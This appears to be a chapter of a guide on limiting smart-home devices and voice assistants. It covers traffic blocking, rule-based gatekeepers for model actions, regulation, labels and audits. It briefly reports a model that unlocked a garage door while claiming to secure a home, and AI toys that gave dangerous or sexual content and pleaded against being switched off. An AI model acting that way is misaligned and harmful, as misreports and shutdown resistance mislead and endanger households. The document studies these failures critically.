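Many routers can run a second Wi-Fi network for guests, with its own password. Devices on it can reach the internet but usually not the computers and phones on the main network. If someone hacks a cheap camera on the guest network, it is harder for them to reach the family's laptop.

Separation can also protect the devices from other people on the Wi-Fi. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* tested replay attacks, in which someone records commands on a local network and sends them again. The copied commands worked on devices including a garage door opener and a kettle. Anyone on the same network could try this, so visitors' phones and the garage door opener are better on different networks.

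When smart devices are on a guest network, a phone on the main network may not be able to find a speaker or control a plug directly. Commands may have to go through the vendor's servers, which makes the home more dependent on its internet connection. Some routers also let devices on the guest network communicate with each other, so a hacked camera could still reach a plug there.

*A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) found 296 papers on defending home devices against attacks, of which 162 dealt mainly with the network and only 25 with the device itself. One likely reason is that people outside the vendor can change a router's rules but not the device's software. However, putting devices on a separate network doesn't restrict what a speaker sends to its vendor or how an assistant uses its permission to open the door.

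### Blocking some of the traffic

A router can also block particular internet addresses that a device contacts, but it is hard to know which ones the device needs. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) worked this out by experiment for 31 devices in *Blocking without Breaking*.

They first recorded every destination that a device contacted while it did its main job, such as switching on a lamp or answering "What is the capital of Italy?" Then they blocked one destination at a time. For each, their software restarted the device, triggered the function and checked the result, usually by comparing screenshots of the app. It repeated this test at least ten times, continuing until at least 80% of the results agreed. If the function still worked, the destination stayed blocked.

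| Device | Destinations contacted | Needed for the main function | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo Dot | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Google Home speaker | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Nest thermostat | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| TP-Link plug | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Amazon Fire TV | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| All 31 devices | 119 | 57 | 62 |

Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted at least one destination they didn't need. None of the advertising companies or other third parties was necessary. Mandalari and colleagues then blocked all the unnecessary destinations for a week and tried each device's main function once a day, and all 217 attempts succeeded.

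That is encouraging, but each device had only seven attempts. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean records, a device that succeeded all seven times could still have a failure rate of up to 35%. The tests also date from 2020, before speakers ran on large language models, so owners of newer speakers can't assume the same destinations are safe to block.

Blocking unnecessary destinations also protects privacy less than their number suggests. In these tests they received only 1,931 bytes in total, while nearly all the data went to destinations that the devices needed. An Echo Dot has to contact an Amazon server to process a spoken question. Blocking that server would keep the recordings in the house, but it would also stop the speaker from answering. Still, even a small message to an unnecessary destination can reveal that someone is at home using a device.

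An unnecessary destination can still be useful. The blocklist for Samsung's smart home hub includes one whose address begins with "fw-update", which suggests that it supplies firmware, the software built into a device. The hub could switch things on and off without it, but blocking it may have cut off security fixes. A household can unblock such an address from time to time to let updates through.

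The rules can take two forms. A deny-list blocks known unnecessary destinations and allows everything else, so it misses new ones. An allow-list permits only the destinations a device is known to need, which is stricter but more likely to break features. For instance, a Honeywell thermostat needed an extra destination to adjust the temperature to the weather, and an allow-list based on its main function would have blocked that destination. The same list can't serve every device, since one Amazon address was necessary for voice commands on an Echo Dot but not for watching YouTube on a Fire TV.

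General blocklists designed for websites are little help. The best of the four that Mandalari and colleagues checked contained six of the 62 unnecessary destinations. Their own list is available through IoTrim, whose blocking software runs on a router. The user identifies each device, and the software applies the matching rules and downloads updates to them. *Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (2025) describes a possible successor that uses machine learning to recognise unnecessary traffic by its characteristics, because lists of approved destinations are often incomplete or out of date. But this method can also make mistakes, and a household would notice one only when something stopped working.

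These tools suit people who are comfortable with routers. *Augmented Reality's Potential for Identifying and Mitigating Home Privacy Leaks* (Cruz, Danek and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler one, a phone app called Privacy Plumber. The user points the phone at a device to see how much data it is sending, and can block the device at set times, such as a speaker overnight. Six people tested the app in a laboratory and became more aware of what their devices might reveal. The app needs a computer running on the same network. Because it blocks the whole device, a mechanical timer on the speaker's plug does much the same job at night.

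### Processing requests at home

"Local" control may cover only part of a request's path. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) explains that an Echo can reach some devices directly over short-range connections such as Zigbee, and others through their manufacturers' servers. A lamp with a direct connection avoids its manufacturer's server, but the recording of the spoken request still has to leave the home first so that Amazon can interpret it.

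A household that wants to process voice requests entirely at home needs to run its own speech recognition and model. In *Amazon quietly disables two key privacy features in its Alexa speakers*, Reid suggests Home Assistant's Voice Preview as an alternative for people unhappy with Alexa's settings. It can process recordings locally, but it works with fewer services and is aimed mainly at people who enjoy tinkering.

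A more capable local assistant needs more powerful equipment. In *Speaking to the Edge*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, Hewitt (2026) built one that ran entirely on a single computer. It responded in 2.7 seconds on average, which is acceptable for controlling a lamp, but few families would buy the computer's high-end graphics card, which had 24 gigabytes of memory, just to control lamps and heaters.

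Running a model at home protects recordings and avoids cloud outages. It doesn't make the model less likely to choose the wrong action, so a local assistant needs limits on its actions too.

### A gatekeeper between the model and the devices

Hewitt limited the system with a gatekeeper, a program that checks each action the model proposes before any device receives it. The gatekeeper contains no AI and follows fixed rules, so it always gives the same result for the same proposal.

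Someone first writes a list of every device in the home, its settings and the values each setting may take. A light can be on or off, with a brightness from 0 to 100%. The heating can run at 14 to 35°C in steps of half a degree. When a person speaks, one model turns the recording into text and another turns the text into a proposed change. The gatekeeper checks the device, setting and value against the list and passes on only the parts that match. For example, if the model proposes dimming a light and changing it to an impossible colour, the gatekeeper can pass on the dimming and reject the colour.

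To test the system, Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to it through a laptop. The gatekeeper intervened in 35 of them. Most of the 35 involved a value the device didn't accept or a setting it didn't have, and two involved devices that didn't exist. The first three rows below come from the test, and the last follows from the sample rules in the thesis.

| What the model proposes | What the rules allow | Result |
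|---|---|---|
| Set the air conditioner to 95 | 14 to 35 | Blocked |
| Lock the bedroom window | Open or closed | Blocked |
| Open a window in the guest room | No such window on the list | Blocked |
| Unlock the front door | Locked or unlocked | Passed |

The last row shows how a gatekeeper can fail. The gatekeeper checks whether an action is on the list, not whether anyone wanted it. Earlier in the thesis, a model was asked to guard the home. It locked the front door, set the garage door to "unlocked" and reported that it had enabled security measures. Rules like those for the front door would let the garage door command through, because "unlocked" is a permitted value. The gatekeeper can guarantee only what someone has written into the rules, although Hewitt describes it as a guarantee of safety.

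A stricter list would help. If the only permitted value for the front door were "locked", the assistant could lock it at bedtime but never unlock it, whatever the model proposed. The maximum heating temperature could be 22°C instead of 35°C. But these rules don't cover time, so a command to run a heater at midnight would pass if "on" were a permitted value. A safer version would need to limit how long the heater could run and perhaps who could start it.

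Strict rules can also block reasonable requests. When someone asked the speaker to pause, the gatekeeper refused because the list had no "pause" setting. Hewitt suggests correcting near misses, for example by moving a value to the nearest permitted one. That might be fine for a volume control, but it would turn the request for 95 into an instruction to set the air conditioner to 35°C. With anything that heats or cools a room, it would be better for the assistant to refuse and ask.

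About 82% of the commands produced the right result, so even with invalid actions blocked, the system still misunderstood or failed to carry out many requests. The test used small lights in place of appliances, so it gives little evidence about how the system would work with real locks or ovens. Someone also has to update the list by hand whenever the home gets a new device, and a mistake in the list can make the system block or allow the wrong actions.

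### A model that can only choose from a list

*Trail* prevents invalid actions at an earlier stage by having its model answer up to three multiple-choice questions instead of writing a command. The questions cover which room the person means, which device in that room and which operation. The options come from the home's list of devices, and each question also has a "none" option so that the model can indicate uncertainty.

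The system then multiplies its confidence in the three answers. Suppose it is 90% sure of the room, 90% sure of the device and 80% sure of the operation:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65

*Trail* acts if the result is at least 0.27, so it would go ahead here. With 60%, 70% and 60%, the result is 0.25, and it refuses. The threshold is low for anything dangerous, because a system that is only 65% sure of each answer scores 0.275 and still acts. *Trail* uses the same threshold for a lamp and a lock. A household would probably want a much higher one for the lock, even if people had to repeat some requests.

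As with the gatekeeper, a permitted action can still be a bad one. When the researchers asked for a room at 21°C to be "a bit warmer", *Trail* set the thermostat to 26°C. This was within the thermostat's range, but few people would call a 5°C increase "a bit warmer". A limit on how far one command can change the temperature would have prevented this, but neither system had one.

*Trail* runs locally and usually answers in under a fifth of a second on a professional graphics card. It handled changes to a home or its description better than an ordinary model trained on the same kind of requests, but its accuracy fell to 68.5% in unfamiliar homes. All the homes were simulated. Families can't yet buy *Trail* or Hewitt's gatekeeper as a finished product, but they can apply the same idea by removing risky devices from the list their assistant can control.

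### When the vendor changes the limits

A company may remove the limits that led a household to choose its device. When Amazon withdrew the Do Not Send Voice Recordings setting in March 2025, it told affected owners that its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. According to Reid, around 0.03% of Echo users had turned the setting on.

Amazon's reason is plausible. Reid notes that processing on the device is still less accurate than in the cloud, and maintaining a separate version for very few people costs money. But the low figure doesn't show that owners were indifferent to privacy, because only some of the more expensive models offered the setting, it was off by default, and many people may never have heard of it. Those who turned it on presumably cared enough to look for it.

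Reid also sees a commercial motive. Amazon lost more than $25 billion on its Alexa devices between 2017 and 2021, and an assistant that books flights or restaurants could earn commission from the companies it recommends. It would need to know a lot about each person's preferences to do this well. This is Reid's analysis and not Amazon's stated reason, but both could be true.

A second change made the remaining privacy setting less attractive. Owners could previously tell Amazon not to save their recordings and still use Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Now, if they choose that setting, they lose Voice ID and the features that depend on it, such as personal calendars.

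Customers whom Amazon later moved to Alexa+ automatically could go back by telling the speaker to exit Alexa+. That is easy for someone who knows about the command, but a person who only notices that the kitchen speaker sounds different may not know that there is a change they can undo. Going back also doesn't restore the recording setting that Amazon had already withdrawn.

Owners can protect themselves by relying, where possible, on limits that the vendor doesn't control. Amazon can remove a privacy setting, but it can't raise the limit on a bank card or reconnect an unplugged speaker. It makes sense to keep a short written list of the limits that exist only in the vendor's app and to check that they're still in place after every major update.

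### What a remote operator can see

A home robot with a remote operator needs limits on the operator as well as on the software. When Joanna Stern tested NEO for the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, 1X said that owners can schedule and approve remote sessions and mark parts of the home as off-limits to the robot, and that the company can blur people in the video.

Scheduling is probably the most useful of these, because the household can choose an hour when the children are at school, put away private papers and warn visitors. But everyone at home has to know the schedule. A lodger who comes back early may walk into the room while a stranger is watching, and the lights on NEO's head help only if the lodger knows what the colours mean.

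Blurring hides less than people might expect. It works only if the software recognises a person, even one half behind a door. Even then, the operator may see a name on an envelope, a medicine packet or a family photograph. Owners should ask whether the operator can hear the room, and whether 1X blurs the video before it leaves the robot or only on its servers, where the company would still receive the original.

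Marking a room as off-limits on the robot's map may keep the robot out but still let its camera see in through an open doorway. Shutting the door works better, and locking it is safer still if the robot has hands.

An incident with robot vacuums shows why it matters what data leaves the house. In *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet. How did screenshots end up on Facebook?* (2022), Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that contract workers had shared private images from test versions of the Roomba online. They had been given the images to label objects in them, which helped train the robots' software. The people in the test had agreed to the recording, and the manufacturer, iRobot, said that the sharing broke its agreements, but those agreements hadn't prevented it. Although these were not ordinary customers' robots, a family can still conclude that shutting the bathroom door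 protects their privacy better than relying on a company's agreements.

### Who sets the limits in a shared home

All the limits described so far depend on someone being entitled to set them. In practice, that person is usually the main account holder, who can often add and remove people, watch cameras from elsewhere, read the history and change routines. Another adult in the home may use the lights every day but be unable to find out who can view the living room camera.

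Geeng and Roesner (2019) interviewed 18 people in shared smart homes for *Who's In Control?* and found that whoever installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Most participants had brought the technology home themselves. They reported few privacy worries among the people they lived with, but those people might have answered differently.

People want permissions in the home to depend on more than whether someone is an owner or a guest. *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things* (He et al., 2018) surveyed 425 people online about who should be able to do what. Their answers varied between functions of the same device and depended on who the person was, where they were and the time of day. A parent might let a babysitter unlock the front door on Thursday evening but not read a log of when the family comes and goes.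 Many apps don't allow a rule like that, so people share a password that gives access to everything.

Zeng and Roesner (2019) built an app with finer controls and tested it in seven households for a month. One feature could limit a person's control to when they were home, which would stop a teenager from flashing the lights from a friend's house. The households generally got along well, and Zeng and Roesner did not claim that their design would work in an abusive one.

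Children need limits on what they can do with the system and some privacy from others who use it. Parents can turn off purchases and prevent the assistant from controlling locks and heat. A lock that reports when a teenager comes home may reassure a parent but feel like surveillance to the teenager. It is fairer for parents and teenagers to agree on such alerts openly, and for parents to drop them as the child gets older.

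Visitors rarely have an account, so they depend on the host to tell them about cameras and microphones. Hosts can give them a temporary door code, which is safer than sharing the family's PIN. A camera in a guest room is best unplugged, so that the guest can see it is off without having to trust an app they can't open.

### When a partner uses the system to control someone

The person who set the limits may be an abusive partner. *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (Freed et al., 2018), a study with 89 participants, examined how abusers use technology. Many of the abusers needed no technical skill. They used ordinary apps and accounts they had a valid login for, or installed ready-made spying software.

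In the New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), Nellie Bowles described one woman whose air conditioner switched off without her touching it and another whose front door code changed every day. Someone who doesn't have the app may think the device is faulty or doubt their own memory.

Most of the limits in this section don't help against a partner who already has access. A firewall keeps strangers out but lets through a command from a partner with the right password, so research on defending the network doesn't address much of this problem. Restarting the router may not help either. In *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems* (2025), testers disconnected devices from the Wi-Fi, gave them new network addresses and restarted the router. Every device continued to accept control from a phone or app that already had access, without requiring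 a new login.

Removing someone's access usually requires deleting them from the account, signing out all other phones and changing the password. If the account belongs to the partner, the device may need a factory reset and a new account. These steps apply to each brand's account, because someone removed from the assistant may still have access through the lock's own app.

Suddenly cutting off an abusive partner's control of home devices can be dangerous. The partner may receive an alert or notice that a camera is off, and become more violent. The change can also destroy evidence. A person in this situation should first contact a domestic abuse service, using a phone or computer that the partner can't monitor, and include the changes in a wider safety plan. It may be safest to wait until they have somewhere else to stay before they regain control of the devices.

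### A set of limits for one family

Suppose two parents live with their eight-year-old daughter, and a babysitter comes on Thursdays. They have a smart speaker in the kitchen, a smart lock on the front door, a Wi-Fi oven and a robot vacuum with a camera. The parents want convenience and don't want to spend weekends maintaining a server.

| Device | Limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | No voice purchases or messages, and a timer that cuts its power from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | The daughter can't order a dollhouse, and nobody needs the speaker at night |
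| Door lock | The speaker can lock it but not open it, the babysitter has a code for Thursdays, and a neighbour keeps a key | An unwanted unlocking is more dangerous than a refusal, and the key covers a dead battery or a cloud outage |
| Oven | No Wi-Fi | Remote heat could start a fire, and the family can manage without preheating |
| Robot vacuum | Guest network, no sharing of images with the maker, and shut bathroom and bedroom doors | It carries a camera around the home, and a door keeps working after an update |

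If the lock's app can't separate locking from unlocking, the parents unlink the lock from the speaker and lock the door by hand. This is slightly less convenient, but it avoids trusting a language model with the front door. If they later want to start the oven from work, they should look for an oven that accepts remote commands only after someone has pressed a button on it. Whoever presses the button can first check that nobody has left a plastic tray inside.

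They decide against blocking individual destinations. Blocking them would help little, because the speaker would still send its recordings to the vendor, and they might cut off the lock's security updates by mistake. If they were more worried about the recordings, they would do better to get rid of the speaker, since the lock and the vacuum work without it.

Both parents have full access to every account, so neither depends on the other to change a setting or see who is using the system. Their daughter knows where the cameras are and how to stop the vacuum. Before relying on the limits, the parents test them by asking the speaker to buy something and to open the door, and by trying the babysitter's code on a Wednesday.

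## Relying on checks by others: rules, labels and independent tests

Few households will test a door lock hundreds of times or watch its network traffic for a month. Most rely on laws that manufacturers must follow, a label on the box or somebody else's test. These checks can reveal what a household could not find out alone, such as whether a vendor really deletes recordings from its servers. But most of them cover security against outsiders rather than how the device itself behaves, so a smart plug that is secure against hackers may still leave a heater on all night.

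The table shows what the main rules for home devices require as of December 2026. Only two require a way to stop a whole device, and both exclude most of the devices people have at home.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Working stop or override | Records of what the device did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK product security law | In force since April 2024 | Not required | Not required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, main duties from December 2027 | Not required | Security-related activity only |
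| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Required, but many household appliances are exempt | Safety decisions of some learning machines, for the authorities |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | For AI in regulated products, from August 2028 | Required, but for few home devices | Automatic logs |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary, with labels due in 2027 | Not part of the scheme | Not part of the scheme |
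| China's ethics standard for humanoid robots | Proposal | For the emotional mode only | Not among the published requirements |

### Security laws in the UK and the EU

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations require makers of connected consumer products to do three things. Each device needs its own password or one that the user sets, so a maker can't ship every camera with the password "admin". The maker has to publish a contact for people who discover security flaws. It also has to state how long it will supply security updates, with an end date.

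The end date is the most useful of these to a buyer, who can use it to compare two door locks. However, the law sets no minimum, so a maker can promise a short period as long as it says so. Makers also declare their own compliance, and no outside laboratory has to test the product first. Regulators can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. But the three duties don't require a product to follow commands, so a plug that ignores the command to turn off at ten breaks none of them.

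The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and more detail within 72 hours, and they must inform affected users. This partly answers how an owner would hear about a problem with their speaker. But manufacturers don't have to report ordinary mistakes, such as an assistant misinterpreting a request and locking someone out.

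The main duties apply to products that reach the market from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Users must be able to erase all their data and settings. Products must also record security-related activity, such as access to data or changes to it. These records could help a household find out who used a lock, but not why a language model locked it.

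The amount of outside checking depends on the type of product. The Act treats smart home assistants, door locks, security cameras and baby monitors as "important" products. An independent body has to assess them unless the manufacturer follows recognised European standards in full. The maker of an ordinary smart plug can assess its own product.

### Where European law requires a stop

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the law that deals most directly with stopping a machine. A machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and most machines also need an emergency stop. For machines that learn, the control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. If learning software performs a safety function, the machine must keep data on its safety decisions for a year.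 This rule is meant to let the authorities check the machine, so it gives owners no right to read the data.

Many home devices fall outside the Regulation because it exempts household appliances already covered by EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi will usually be exempt. Motorised furniture is not exempt, so the rules on stopping apply to a bed that can get stuck upright. Robotic lawnmowers are not exempt either, because they count as garden machinery. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry is a household appliance. Buyers can check the robot's declaration of conformity, where the manufacturer lists the EU laws it claims to have followed.

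The AI Act has the most explicit rule on overrides. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. But a home device is normally high-risk only if its AI serves a safety function in a product that legally needs an outside assessment. A speaker that switches lamps or a thermostat that learns a schedule will rarely qualify. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law moved the start dates for these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

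For everyday assistants, the AI Act mainly requires disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Someone who bought a speaker to talk to Alexa already knows this, so the disclosure gives them no new information.

### China's proposal for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards, including an ethics standard for humanoid robots. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on plans to write the standards, so no robot has to meet any of them yet. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the plan allows 18 months to draft each standard, which would mean finished texts around the middle of 2028.

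The state news agency Xinhua described the contents. According to its reporters 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, the ethics standard would require robots to:

- keep indicating that they are robots while switched on
- have a one-touch control that turns off the emotional mode
- get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact
- avoid encouraging emotional dependence
- delete data within set time limits, and erase all of it irreversibly when someone scraps the robot.

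HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* calls the one-touch control a "kill switch", which could mislead people because it would turn off only the emotional behaviour. The robot could still keep walking towards the stairs, so a family would need a separate way to stop the motors. Eastern Eye adds that the control could be physical or digital, so it might be just a button in an app.

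Accounts of the identification rule also differ, and nobody can settle which is right until there is a draft text. Xinhua describes a continuous reminder, while Eastern Eye describes a notice each time the robot starts and further reminders from time to time. The difference matters to someone with dementia, who may have forgotten the morning's notice by lunchtime.

Rules on stopping the whole robot seem more likely to appear in the companion standards, which include ones on electrical and mechanical safety. In August, MIIT had also published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that these would include methods for testing and grading what robots can do. A buyer would learn more about a robot's predictability from a grade based on a common test than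 from a manufacturer's demonstration.

HeadTopics reports that three of China's largest robot makers, Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, helped draft the ethics rules. The companies know what is technically feasible, but they also have an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. The rules would cover many robots. Global Times quotes an official forecast that China will build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026.

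### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, is preparing a voluntary label for connected home products called the Cyber Trust Mark. HSToday's *FCC Adopts Voluntary ‘Cyber Trust Mark’ Labeling Rule for IoT Devices* lists strong default passwords, data protection, software updates and security incident detection among the label's criteria. Like the UK law, the label doesn't require an override.

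The Cyber Trust Mark label has been slow to arrive. The government announced it in July 2023, and the rules took effect in August 2024. The company running the scheme withdrew in December 2025, partly because of the FCC chairman's concerns about its ties to China, and the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as its replacement in April 2026. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the FCC now aims to have labels on products in 2027. The exact security requirements and testing methods are still undecided.

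The FCC is asking for comments until 23 December on how the label should work. It proposes that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). A committee of stakeholders wanted five years, to spare manufacturers extra work, but FCC officials worried that five-year-old checks would miss newer threats. Even three years is a long time for a speaker whose software changes every couple of weeks. The FCC is also considering more frequent post-sale checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products.

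The label will cover only part of the path a request takes. Legal 500 explains that a certified product includes the device, its app and the manufacturer's servers, but not outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control. A mark on the smart plug would therefore not cover another company's assistant that sends commands to the plug. Even if both products carried the mark, a command such as "off at ten" could fail to pass from one company's system to the other's.

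A missing label won't prove much, because the labelling scheme is voluntary and excludes all products from certain companies, however well made the products are. These include companies that the US government classes as Chinese military companies.

### What buyers make of labels

A label can help only people who notice and understand it. In *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the Cyber Trust Mark, from a simple one to more detailed ones, in an online survey of 518 people who had bought connected devices. Some participants received a short explanation first. Participants preferred the two more detailed labels and used them correctly. They were especially interested in the privacy information.

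The QR code did less well. The explanation helped people understand its purpose but made only a modest difference to whether they scanned it. This is a problem for the official plan, which requires shoppers to scan the code to find the promised support period. A shopper who doesn't scan it will see the mark on a camera, but not that the camera's updates end in two years.

People seem willing to pay for what they learn from a label. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2023) gave 180 people purchase decisions in which it was in their interest to state honestly what a device was worth to them. Participants would pay significantly more for better security and privacy. They most valued cloud storage that didn't identify them. They least valued replacing a password with a login that needs more than one proof of identity, mainly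 because they expected it to be a nuisance.

Both experiments showed people the label and asked them to consider it. Shoppers may never look at the back of the box, so the results are better evidence of whether people understand a label than of whether they notice it. The labels also covered security and privacy, not whether a device responds correctly to commands. A buyer might reasonably take an official mark to mean that a heater works properly, and feel more in control of it than the mark justifies. To help buyers judge how much control they will have, it would be more useful to print on the box which buttons work without the internet.

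### How outsiders test a device they can't open

Independent researchers usually have no access to a vendor's servers, so they change what goes into the system and look for differences in what comes out. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* to test whether using Alexa affects the advertisements people see. Amazon encrypts the recordings sent to its servers, so the researchers could not read them and examined the advertisements instead.

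1. They set up Amazon accounts with Echo speakers and gave each account an invented interest, such as fashion or pets.
2. They installed Alexa skills that matched the interest and spoke to them. One account did none of this, for comparison.
3. They visited websites from each account and recorded the advertisements and the prices that advertisers offered to show them.
4. They asked Amazon for the data it held on the accounts and looked for interests it had inferred.

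Advertisers offered up to 30 times as much to reach some of the accounts with an interest as to reach the comparison account. The most likely explanation is that the accounts had used Alexa differently. The researchers concluded that Amazon infers interests from how people use the speaker and uses those interests to target advertising, and that its privacy policies often didn't make this clear.

Amazon disputed the findings, saying that many rested on inaccurate inferences and that it doesn't share Alexa requests with advertising networks. Both accounts could be partly true. An advertiser could pay more for someone in a "pets" category without receiving the person's Alexa requests. An outside audit can show that using the speaker has an effect, but it is much weaker evidence of how that effect comes about. These tests also predate Alexa+, so they can't show how Amazon uses conversations with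 the new assistant.

Consumer organisations more often test the product behaviour that users see. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund talked to children's toys containing AI chatbots. Some told the testers where to find knives or matches. A teddy bear called Kumma discussed sexual topics in detail. Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to go, much like the robot that begged people in Germany not to switch it off. The safeguards tended to weaken during longer conversations, so a parent who tried a toy for two minutes could easily have missed these problems.

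The test quickly led FoloToy, the maker of Kumma, to take the bear off sale. The company brought it back shortly afterwards, saying that it had reviewed the bear's safety. It has since changed the bear, so the test results describe an older version. Anyone reading a product test should check its date and, if possible, the software version. They should also check what the testers measured, because a top score for sound quality or cleaning doesn't show whether the device stops when told.

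### What a court case can uncover

Unlike researchers and parents, regulators can demand internal documents. In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of breaking the law on children's online privacy. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. Even then, it failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles.

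No test at home would have found this. A parent who deleted a recording would have seen it disappear from the app and had good reason to think that the child's words were gone too. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled the case for $25 million. The order required it to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and location data, and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete.

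The case suggests that regulators can uncover such practices, but it is weaker evidence that the penalties deter them. Amazon's revenue in 2023 was about $575 billion, so the $25 million penalty equaled roughly 23 minutes of revenue. The rules on using deleted data may have mattered more, since recordings are valuable for training speech recognition. The settlement also came only after the alleged violations had affected families for years.

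Courts may have to decide cases about home robots before there are specific rules for them. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq argues that the United States has no coherent rules for humanoids at home, and that existing rules assume that machines behave predictably. After an injury, the two sides would argue over the robot's decision logs, its sensor data and the exact version of the model it was running, most of which only the manufacturer is likely to have. A home insurance policy might pay for a visitor's injury but probably not for a claim that the robot had recorded the visitor without permission. Owners can ask their insurer about both kinds of claim before the robot arrives.

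### When vendor support ends

A device can pass every check when someone buys it and still lose functions later if the vendor stops supporting it. How much control the owner keeps depends on how the device was built.

On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, which date from 2011 and 2012. The thermostats stopped receiving security updates, and owners could no longer change the temperature from their phones. They could still set it with the dial, and schedules on the device still worked.

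Belkin did much the same with most of its Wemo smart plugs and switches on 31 January 2026. The app and voice control through Alexa or Google's assistant stopped working. The buttons on the devices still worked, and plugs that owners had already connected to Apple's home system, which can control them locally, stayed connected.

Moxie, a robot companion for children, cost $799 and relied on remote servers for its conversations. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in December 2024, the company warned that the robot would stop working and offered parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Some owners later revived their robots with OpenMoxie, software that runs on a home computer, but this took more technical skill than most families have.

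Buyers often can't find out in advance how long support will last. In 2024, FTC staff looked at the web pages of 184 connected products and found that 163 (89%) didn't state how long the product would receive software updates. The UK and EU rules on end dates address this, but a company can promise security updates without promising to keep every server running. If the company goes bankrupt, both the updates and the servers may stop.

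The offline test described earlier gives a rough preview of a shutdown. Controls that still work with the router's cable unplugged are the most likely to outlast the vendor. An app may pass this half-hour test and still fail later if it has to check the owner's login with a server from time to time.
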